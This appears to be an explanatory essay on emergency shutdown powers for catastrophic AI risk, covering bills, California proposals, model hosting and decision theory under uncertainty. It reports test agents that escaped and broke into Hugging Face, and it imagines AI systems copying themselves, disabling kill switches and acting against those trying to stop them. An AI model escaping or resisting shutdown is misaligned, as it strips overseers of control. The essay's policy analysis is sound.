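# Emergency Measures for Catastrophic AI Risks: The Case for a Narrow Backstop and How One Is Designed

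## What a narrow emergency backstop is

A narrow emergency backstop for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of legal powers and technical means that a government or developer keeps in reserve against a catastrophe, alongside ordinary safety work. If an AI system were about to help someone release a biological weapon, or had escaped its developer's control, officials or engineers could use the backstop to stop or restrict that system immediately, and would lift the restriction once the danger had passed. Other industries have had equivalents for decades. Refineries and chemical plants, for example, have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) begins its account of AI shutdown with these systems. The AI version is popularly called a "kill switch", though that term covers only part of the subject.

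### Four features

A narrow emergency backstop covers only catastrophic outcomes. It excludes fraud, biased hiring software and bad medical advice from chatbots, however much harm they add up to, because other laws and developers' everyday work deal with them. Developers may have to keep a stopping mechanism in working order, but the emergency powers don't restrict any model until a trigger occurs, meaning an event, measurement or finding that the rules name in advance. Restrictions then take effect quickly, before an investigation or trial could finish. They are temporary, and end either on a fixed date or when officials lift them because the danger is over.

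Emergency measures that can be imposed quickly should also be temporary. Officials who act within hours have little evidence and will sometimes be wrong, and an expiry date limits the harm from their mistakes. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary determination, but that order would lapse within 45 days. A final order could follow, but it would require a written finding and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

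A California proposal from November 2026 has all four features. The state's Government Operations Agency recommended letting officials order a developer to halt a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect immediately, with judicial review to follow. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The recommendations are not binding, and California will not have this power unless legislation grants it.

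Organisations other than governments could also run a backstop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) outlines one for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people do. Any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt to training. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and training would resume only after the technical team had given the board a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that continuing poses no intolerable risk.

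### Ordinary mitigation and broad measures

Ordinary mitigation is the continuous work of testing, safeguards, monitoring, audits and security. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is an example. It requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks that explain how they test their models for dangerous capabilities and which precautions they take when a model crosses a threshold (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Like a backstop, the law addresses catastrophic risk, but it differs in timing. Developers owe these duties every day, whether or not anything is wrong, and nothing in them lets the state stop a model.

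Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of preparation to fire-resistant building codes and fire escapes, and say they are more interested in the building codes. Chinese emergency law draws the distinction more precisely, dividing the handling of any disaster into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The safety frameworks fit the first two phases, and most of what a backstop does falls in the response phase. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* makes a reasonable case for giving the everyday part most of the attention. It argues for keeping unlikely catastrophes in sight while prioritizing the risks that engineers can already measure and reduce. A backstop is compatible with that ordering, at least in principle.

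Broad measures, most clearly a general pause, also differ from a backstop because they apply to dangerous and harmless models alike. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites the bill as a sign of lawmakers' fears. The pause would be temporary, like a backstop, but it would apply even if no particular system had become dangerous.

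A licence requirement for every model is broad in the same sense, and China comes close to having one. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require the provider of any public-facing model that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register the model and pass a security assessment before release. Other plans would tie the licence to computing power. One of them, *A Narrow Path*, combines such a licence with a two-decade ban on superintelligence, as summarised in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). In the United States, by contrast, an executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

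Broad and narrow measures risk different errors. A pause or a licensing requirement delays many harmless models in order to catch a few dangerous ones. A narrow backstop leaves almost every model alone, but people may use it too late, or against a system they can no longer stop.

The border is less firm in practice than the definitions suggest, because the same machinery can serve both purposes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish an "Off Switch", the standing technical, legal and institutional ability to stop AI development on demand, from a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. They want an Off Switch because they expect to need a Halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where both work, describes in its *Summary* of their agenda how a disaster that governments took for a warning shot might lead to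 a short pause. Under a proposed California ballot initiative, one commission would issue both annual certifications to AI companies and emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. So a backstop's limits come mostly from the rules on when officials may use it, on which systems and for how long, and not from the hardware.

### How developers build, host and use a frontier model

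The options for stopping an AI system depend on where it physically is and who operates each part of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Its core is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting enormous quantities of text, code and images. Developers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the FRONTIER Act would set the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months. A training run of this size therefore occupies a large building full of specialised hardware for a long time, which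 makes it hard to hide and, in principle, easy to interrupt.

The next stage is post-training, in which developers add skills and safeguards by training the model further on selected examples and rewarding it for good answers or completed tasks. The finished weights are a file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run a copy, which is why theft of the weights matters so much. Some developers publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight. Barnett and colleagues warn that once powerful weights are public, preventing their use becomes very hard, because there is no longer a single operator whom a government could order to stop.

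Most developers of leading models keep them in data centres that they own or rent from a cloud company. Many copies of a popular model run at once to produce answers, a process called inference. Customers have no access to the weights. They send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can slow those requests, filter them, or refuse them from a particular account. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, used these controls to sell one model in two forms. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, while the public received Claude Fable 5, the same model with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one. Withdrawing a dangerous capability can be as simple as changing such a filter, provided that the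 dangerous requests come through the interface.

An agent is harder to contain. A surrounding program lets the model act through tools. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to run code or open a web page, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. This loop may repeat thousands of times without a person reading any of it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that agents can run code, conduct financial transactions and interact with critical systems. To do this, they often hold passwords and access keys. Perez treats an agent as an assembly of model, tools, credentials, cloud services and human users, with control divided among many parties. If the developer cuts off the model, the agent gets no further instructions, but this does not stop a payment it has already sent or a program it has already started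 on someone else's machine.

There are therefore many places to intervene. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restricting training, post-training and inference, and point out that limits on training matter much less once a dangerous system exists. Feldgoise and colleagues look at the equipment instead. A different company may control each level, from the chips to the network, and that company may not be the developer. The action at each level can also be small or large. An operator could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, or block one internet address or many. Larger actions disrupt more people who have nothing to do with the incident.

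### Three families of measure

There are three types of emergency measures for AI. Shutdown stops or restricts a running system. Compute caps limit the computing power available for training or running AI systems, to delay dangerous capabilities or reduce their spread. Incident response organises how people detect an emergency, contain it, restart the system and learn from what happened.

California's recommendations of November 2026 draw on each of these. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists a state power to order an immediate shutdown, wider incident reporting, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would apply to an activity rather than a quantity of FLOP, though it comes with a duty to disclose how much computing power goes into automating AI development.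 Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The package also includes licensed auditors and whistleblower protections, which are ordinary mitigation. Headlines called the whole package a kill switch, but most of it would operate all the time, not only in an emergency.

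### How large a catastrophe

The word "catastrophic" covers a very wide range. The Senate Bill 53 figure below comes from CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and the lowest comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending bill on shutdown orders.

| Source | Scale of harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage from unintended AI conduct | Pending bill |
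| Senate Bill 53, in CalMatters | 50 or more deaths, or over $1 billion of theft or damage | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Pending bill |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage | Scholarly definition |
| Barnett and Scher | Human extinction | Research agenda |

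Philosophers who write about existential risk are concerned with the outcomes at the bottom of this table, meaning the death of everyone or a loss from which humanity could never recover, such as permanent subjection to machines. Eight billion deaths is about 160 million times as many as fifty, and the events between those extremes include an engineered pandemic that kills millions but leaves civilisation standing.

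A backstop that suits one of these targets may be useless for another. After an accident that kills fifty people, others can investigate and write better rules, as they do after air crashes. No one would be left to do that after an extinction, so a measure against it has to work before the harm, on warning signs alone. The opponent may also differ. When a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer will usually want to help, and closing an account may be enough. In the outcome that Barnett and Scher fear most, the AI system itself is pursuing aims that conflict with human survival, and it may have copied itself or disabled the mechanism meant to stop it.

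Arguments about backstops go wrong when they apply reasoning about one scale of harm to another. An argument based on the value of all future generations does not show that a minister should be able to suspend a model over a possible fifty deaths. A shutdown power that works well against a cyberattack gives little assurance that it would work against a system that can outwit its operators. The legal definitions also restrict the kind of harm as well as its size. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a weapon or a model that evades control, and it excludes losses in share value. A slow catastrophe, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, would not obviously meet the definition at any point.

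### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to keep a way to shut them down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In September 2026 he ordered a study of the same idea. Between the veto and the order, AI systems were stopped twice. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company, which could not sort its users by nationality, withdrew both from everyone until the end of the month. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose own defenders stopped them. Perez observes that neither stop relied on a law made for AI, since the first was an export control and the second was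 a private firm's security. He found binding stopping requirements in only seven of the forty governance instruments he surveyed. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) describes warnings that came from inside the industry in September, including a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the improvement of AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee by late November and that its sponsor wanted it passed before the Congress ended.

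This leaves two separate questions open. The first is whether a narrow backstop is justified, given that the outcomes it targets are unlikely, nobody has reliable probabilities for them, and emergency powers can themselves do damage. The second is whether anyone can make one work on AI systems that run as many copies at once, that several companies control between them, and that may act against the people trying to stop them.

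## The argument that rare disasters dominate the expected harm

The expected harm from a technology is the sum of every possible loss, each multiplied by its probability. A very unlikely disaster can make up much of that sum if it is large enough. If a few extreme events account for most of the expected harm from AI, a measure that works only against those events could reduce expected harm as much as all the everyday work on smaller ones. Whether extreme events account for that much depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger.

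### A power-law model of losses

A power law, also called a Pareto distribution, is a simple model in which extreme losses can dominate. Let *m* be the smallest loss in the model. The probability that an event causes a loss greater than *x* is

(*m*/*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>

The exponent *a* controls how fast large losses become rare. When *a* is 2, for instance, multiplying the size of the loss by ten divides the chance of exceeding it by a hundred. As long as *a* is greater than 1, the average loss is finite and equals *am*/(*a* − 1). Adding up the expected loss from all events above a threshold *t*, and dividing by that average, gives the share of the expected loss that those events carry:

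(*m*/*t*)<sup>*a*−1</sup>

Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million and the threshold is $1 billion, the level of theft or damage in California's Senate Bill 53. The threshold is then 1,000 times the smallest loss, so small changes in the exponent have very large effects.

| Exponent *a* | Events above the threshold | Share of expected loss they carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 in 1,070 | 93% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
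| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

With an exponent of 1.1, halving the harm from billion-dollar events would reduce the total expected loss by a quarter. Halving the harm from all smaller events would achieve the same reduction, but would mean dealing with 1,999 of every 2,000 events. With an exponent of 2, the first measure would reduce the total by 0.05% and the second by almost half. These figures leave out costs, so a programme for smaller events could still be better value if it cost much less. The model also does not show that a backstop could halve the harm from extreme events.

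Past experience can be a badly misleading guide to losses like these. With an exponent of 1.1, the average event costs $11 million, but half of all events cost less than $1.9 million. A regulator with records of a hundred incidents would have about a 95% chance of having seen none above $1 billion. Records without such an event would, on average, show a mean loss only half the true one. A long run of modest AI incidents is therefore weak evidence that the expected harm is modest.

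It also gives no evidence that AI losses follow this particular curve. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from an insurance model in which total losses depend on how often events occur and how large the loss from each one is. They argue that analysts cannot specify the size of the losses for frontier AI, because many possible disasters have neither happened nor been imagined. The result depends on the choice of curve. If losses followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, events more than ten times the average would account for about 0.05% of the expected loss. Under the power law with an exponent of 1.1, they would account for over 60%. So the argument needs an independent reason to expect a fat tail, in which the probability of a loss falls so slowly with its size that extreme losses can dominate the average.

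### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) gave a general reason in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He argued that losses tend to look fat-tailed to anyone estimating their spread from limited evidence, even if the true distribution has a thin tail. He called his main result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's model has two dates, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption, after all climate damage, is uncertain, and he works with its logarithm, *y*. He sets present consumption to 1, so *y* = 0 means no change, and each drop of 1 in *y* cuts consumption by about 63%. He asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little. Under a standard utility function, its value is proportional to e<sup>−η*y*</sup>, where η measures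 aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

If *y* follows a bell curve whose standard deviation everyone knows, the answer is finite. An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as consumption falls, but the probabilities in the tail of a bell curve shrink faster than the value grows. Weitzman then makes the standard deviation unknown, so people have to infer it from a finite number of observations, which he compares to the findings of separate scientific studies. Many standard deviations are compatible with the same observations, so a sensible forecast averages over many narrow and wide bell curves, with most weight on those that fit the evidence best. The wide curves get little weight, but they supply nearly all the probability far from the centre.

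This average is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has a tail that shrinks only as a power of *y*. The exponent, *n* + *k* in Weitzman's notation, combines the number of observations with the strength of prior knowledge. If the exponent is 10, an outcome at *y* = −20 is at most about a thousand times less likely than one at *y* = −10, but an extra unit of consumption there is nearly 500 million times as valuable. Further out, the value keeps growing faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. Weitzman treats this as equivalent to a willingness to give up all output to avoid the risk.

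More evidence pushes the problem further into the tail, but no finite amount removes it. Most observations come from the middle of the distribution, and by definition few come from catastrophes. The conclusion depends on what people believe before they see any evidence. Someone who could rule out very large standard deviations firmly enough in advance would get a finite answer, though Weitzman thinks that answer would depend heavily on that assumption.

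### Are the losses bounded?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objected to the utility function. The infinity comes from futures in which people have almost nothing and an extra unit of consumption is almost infinitely valuable. At *y* = −10, consumption is one part in 22,000 of its present level, and nobody could live on that. Pindyck argued that the value of an extra unit must have a ceiling, which makes the expected value finite even if the tail is fat. A thin-tailed distribution can then even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the ceiling, people's risk aversion and how damage grows.

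Millner, another climate economist, shows that applying results from social choice theory can lead a society to treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though each person's loss of utility is bounded. He finds this counterintuitive and proposes a different welfare measure that gives catastrophes less weight and works better when population size changes.

Weitzman anticipated the demand for a limit. His own model includes a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and he ties that level to what people pay to reduce their risk of death. With η = 2 and a life valued at 100 times annual consumption, the floor is 1% of present consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor drops to 0.1%. Any such floor gives a finite answer, but one that depends on a number nobody knows. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) explains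 that this sensitivity was his point and that the infinity was only a formal way of expressing it. He also compares the choice between fat and thin tails to buying fire insurance. If one expert says a house needs cover and an equally credible expert says it doesn't, the owner has more to lose by wrongly going without than by buying cover that wasn't needed.

Under this reply, it is still a mistake to ignore extreme outcomes, but the theorem can no longer be used to set a budget. Weitzman concedes that fat tails favour stronger action on climate but leave it unclear how much stronger. Pindyck's result also weakens the insurance comparison, because a fat tail does not always justify more spending once losses have a limit.

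The simpler power-law argument still holds when losses are bounded. If the exponent is 1.1 and losses above $100 trillion are impossible, events above $1 billion still account for about 40% of the expected loss. For AI, the theorem applies mainly to threats to civilisation. A disaster that kills fifty people causes a clearly limited loss, and Weitzman accepts that fat tails are not a major concern when a loss can affect only one part of what a society has.

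Nordhaus and other critics also argued that people could wait, learn how serious climate change was going to be, and correct course. Weitzman agrees that this would make the problem far simpler if the climate responded quickly, but it doesn't, because about 35% of added carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000. AI is a mixed case, since a company can withdraw a model it hosts but not weights it has published. A backstop is a way to correct course, so its value depends on how much of the tail consists of disasters that people could still stop after the first warning signs. If most of the tail consists of events that become irreversible before anyone notices them, a fat tail supports prevention rather than a backstop.

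### When the risk estimate is itself wrong

A developer or government might accept all this and still reply that its analysts have looked at a particular danger and found it negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low estimate deserves less trust than it seems to. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

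P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

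Serious errors are common enough to make the example realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. A sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model built from it and correct calculations. If each had a 99% chance of being right, the argument would still fail about 3% of the time.

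The safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, became a test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the machine would create a disastrous black hole. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a small number on its own. If the calculation is right, disaster is almost impossible, but the remaining risk depends on how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

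Correcting an error in an ordinary risk estimate could lower it as easily as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, so nearly any correction will raise it. Analysts can reduce this problem by finding a second argument that does not rely on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

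The method's weak point is its estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The example uses one in a thousand, but that is a guess, and the correction would be negligible if the true figure were one in a billion. The method is still useful for judging AI safety cases. A developer may have good grounds for concluding that a model is safe, but it cannot credibly claim a risk of one in a billion if such assessments go wrong one time in a hundred and the errors could conceal something dangerous. A backstop would help if the assessment were wrong. The correction barely changes an estimate that is already high. In the paper's illustration, 10% might become 10.001%.

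### Several catastrophes at once

AI is only one possible source of disaster. Nordhaus objected that anyone who accepted the dismal theorem would face an endless supply of infinitely bad prospects. Weitzman answered that there were only about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate change. His list included "runaway computer systems", pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation, and he conceded that each might deserve its own rough estimate.

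Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a measure can pass a cost-benefit test on its own but fail once society has paid for others. In their model, preventing each catastrophe permanently costs society a fixed share of its consumption. Each payment leaves people poorer, so the next one hurts more.

Suppose there are five possible catastrophes, people would give up 20% of their consumption to prevent any one of them, and preventing each costs 15% of consumption. Each is therefore worth preventing on its own. But under their formula, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society does best to prevent only two. Preventing all five would leave people slightly worse off than preventing none.

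The effect is large here because the costs are enormous. When each measure costs a small fraction of a percent, the payments hardly affect one another and separate assessments are nearly right. A backstop held in reserve is probably closer to that case than a permanent pause on AI development, provided a mistaken halt would also cost little. Some of the backstop's benefits would overlap with those of other programmes. Stopping a model that was helping someone make a biological weapon would also reduce the risk of a pandemic, so analysts should not count that benefit in full under both headings.

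### The charge of fanaticism

Reasoning from expected harm can lead to conclusions that almost everyone finds absurd. Suppose a stranger threatens to cause an astronomical disaster unless a passer-by hands over a wallet. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the passer-by multiplies its tiny probability by a large enough harm, paying looks like the right decision. The stranger can overcome any doubt by threatening a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and the same reasoning could justify banning almost anything.

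Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) makes the underlying view precise. Fanaticism is the view that for any certain, modest good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of it is better than having the certain good. Wilkinson accepts this because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone exchanges a guaranteed benefit for a vastly greater one that is very slightly less likely. This seems reasonable, and so does each further exchange on the same terms, but after enough of them only a minute chance of an immense benefit is left. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must either refuse one of the exchanges, despite the far greater benefit it offers for a tiny drop in probability, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

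In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton (2019) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of case. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will keep accepting gambles that almost certainly ruin them, so they should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This matches how people live, since nobody plans their day around every possible freak accident.

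Monton's rule is difficult to apply because officials must decide what counts as one risk. If a thousand companies each release a thousand models, and each release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator who rounds each chance down to zero will ignore a combined probability of about 63% that at least one catastrophe occurs. A rule that ignores small probabilities can be safe only if officials apply it to the whole policy over its whole life, instead of to each decision separately. A standing backstop would cover many models for many years, so the combined probability is what matters.

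The dispute matters for AI only if the probability of disaster is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings of very large disasters seriously even when the disasters are unlikely, replies to the mugging objection by pointing out that the claimed probabilities for AI are nowhere near that small. The strength of this reply depends on how reliable those estimates are.

### How large are the estimates for AI?

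Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated the severity of 24 kinds of risk, but only in the areas they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to rights and institutions on a civilisational scale.

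The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations would add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome for four of the most severe risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
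| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10% under business as usual, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more with mitigations. The experts thus expected ordinary mitigation to remove a large part of the danger but leave a substantial remainder. That remainder does not measure what a backstop could prevent, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether any particular measure would work. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so some participants may have assumed that these included emergency powers.

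A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic, so 21.5% is not the probability of a million deaths, let alone human extinction. The organisers first set this threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The 24 probabilities cannot be added together, because one disaster could fall under several categories.

The panel may also have been unusually worried. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some had volunteered themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records do. They mention forecasting tournaments with estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, although one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as an event that killed around 800 million people.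 The gap therefore reflects both the definitions and the people asked, in unknown proportions. Such large disagreement is one reason some analysts prefer decision rules that don't use probabilities.

Even the lowest of these figures is far from a Pascal's mugging. With 800 million lives at stake, a probability of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. The value of a backstop also depends on the chance that it would make the difference. If it would avert one in every hundred such catastrophes, the probability that it averts one is one in a million, and the expected saving is 800 lives. At $10 million a life, a common order of magnitude in American cost-benefit analysis, that would justify spending $8 billion. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an assumption, but the calculation doesn't depend on infinite losses or on the value of all future generations.

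The charge has more force against arguments that do depend on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes. If someone defends a measure with almost no chance of working by appealing to trillions of people who might one day live, the conclusion depends on a product that Monton would set to zero.

Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford University, begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. Jones then allows for uncertainty about the size of the AI risk and about how well spending would reduce it. In most of the cases he considers, the best level of spending is at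 least 1% of output a year, or around $300 billion for the United States, even with no weight on future generations.

His result is a budget for reducing existential risk in general, and its size depends on how effective the spending is. If emergency shutdown would fail against the most dangerous systems, even a budget that large would be better spent on something else.

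## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Jones's budget, like any calculation of expected harm, starts from a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a probability on each possible outcome, from uncertainty, where they know what could happen but not how likely it is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a range of cases in between. Under what he calls bounded uncertainty, a regulator might know only that the probability of a disaster lies between 1% and 5%. If the bounds were 1% and 99%, the regulator would be almost as badly off as with no bounds at all.

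Deep uncertainty is a wider term for situations where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

### Why AI catastrophe fits the description

Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear meltdown without having seen many. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, such as component failures and human errors, gave each a probability and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard to repeat for AI. The method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a machine may fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose system working in open-ended surroundings. The harm also depends on people outside the system, including attackers and the organisations defending against them.

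Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus even on how a risk model should be structured. Two teams that used different structures for the same scenario would struggle to compare their results. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. Data are also scarce. Benchmarks can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not how often anyone will do harm with it, and incident records often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts can fill the gaps with judgement, but they need data to calibrate it, and no AI system has yet caused a disaster of the kind they are trying to predict. Their estimates range from below 0.4% in some forecasting tournaments to as high as 21.5% in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

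Some economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that analysts may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, a government that doesn't prepare to stop a dangerous AI system implicitly assigns a low probability to the danger. Sunstein agrees that probabilities can be inferred from choices, but he points out that they can also be inferred from how his two Labradors react to cars and strange noises. This doesn't show that the dogs know the odds, or that anyone should act on the inferred numbers.

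### Rules that do without probabilities

Maximin is the simplest rule for such cases. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker instead calculates, for each way the world might turn out, how much worse each option would be than the best one available. This shortfall is the option's regret, and the decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

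An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows that these rules can lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying. Some scientists think adding iron acetate would save it, others that it will recover anyway, and others that it will die either way. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water as a loss of 5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the largest possible loss is then 12, compared with 17 if the chemical is added and the lake still dies. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because the largest regret from adding it is 5, compared with 7 from doing nothing when the chemical would have worked. Sven Ove Hansson, who devised the example, considers doing nothing the precautionary choice.

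Under the principle of insufficient reason, people who know nothing about the probabilities treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because they have no more reason to think the probabilities equal than to think them unequal.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a procedure for finding a policy that does acceptably well in most plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Analysts simulate a few candidate policies under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, including models that contradict one another. They look for the conditions in which each policy does badly, adjust the policy to cope with them and run the simulations again.

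### When is maximin reasonable?

Maximin, if applied everywhere, would rule out almost any activity that could conceivably end in disaster, so its defenders limit it to special cases. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Using global warming as his example, he suggested that regulators facing such risks might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. In his 2024 essay, which includes AI among its examples, he gives more weight to how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes and to what people would lose by guarding against it. He argues that regulators can often assess both without knowing any probabilities.

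The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had already set out such conditions, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice. He imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 matters little next to being shot. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) limits maximin to cases where people lack reliable probabilities, care little for the potential gains and face unacceptable outcomes. He later added that the threat must be realistic. He thinks climate change meets the conditions, partly because stabilising emissions would cost "only" about 2% of world production.

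AI largely meets the condition that the probabilities are unknown, because nobody has reliable ones, although the published estimates suggest rough limits. People who trust the survey's figures don't need maximin, since Saeri and colleagues say a 10% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks.

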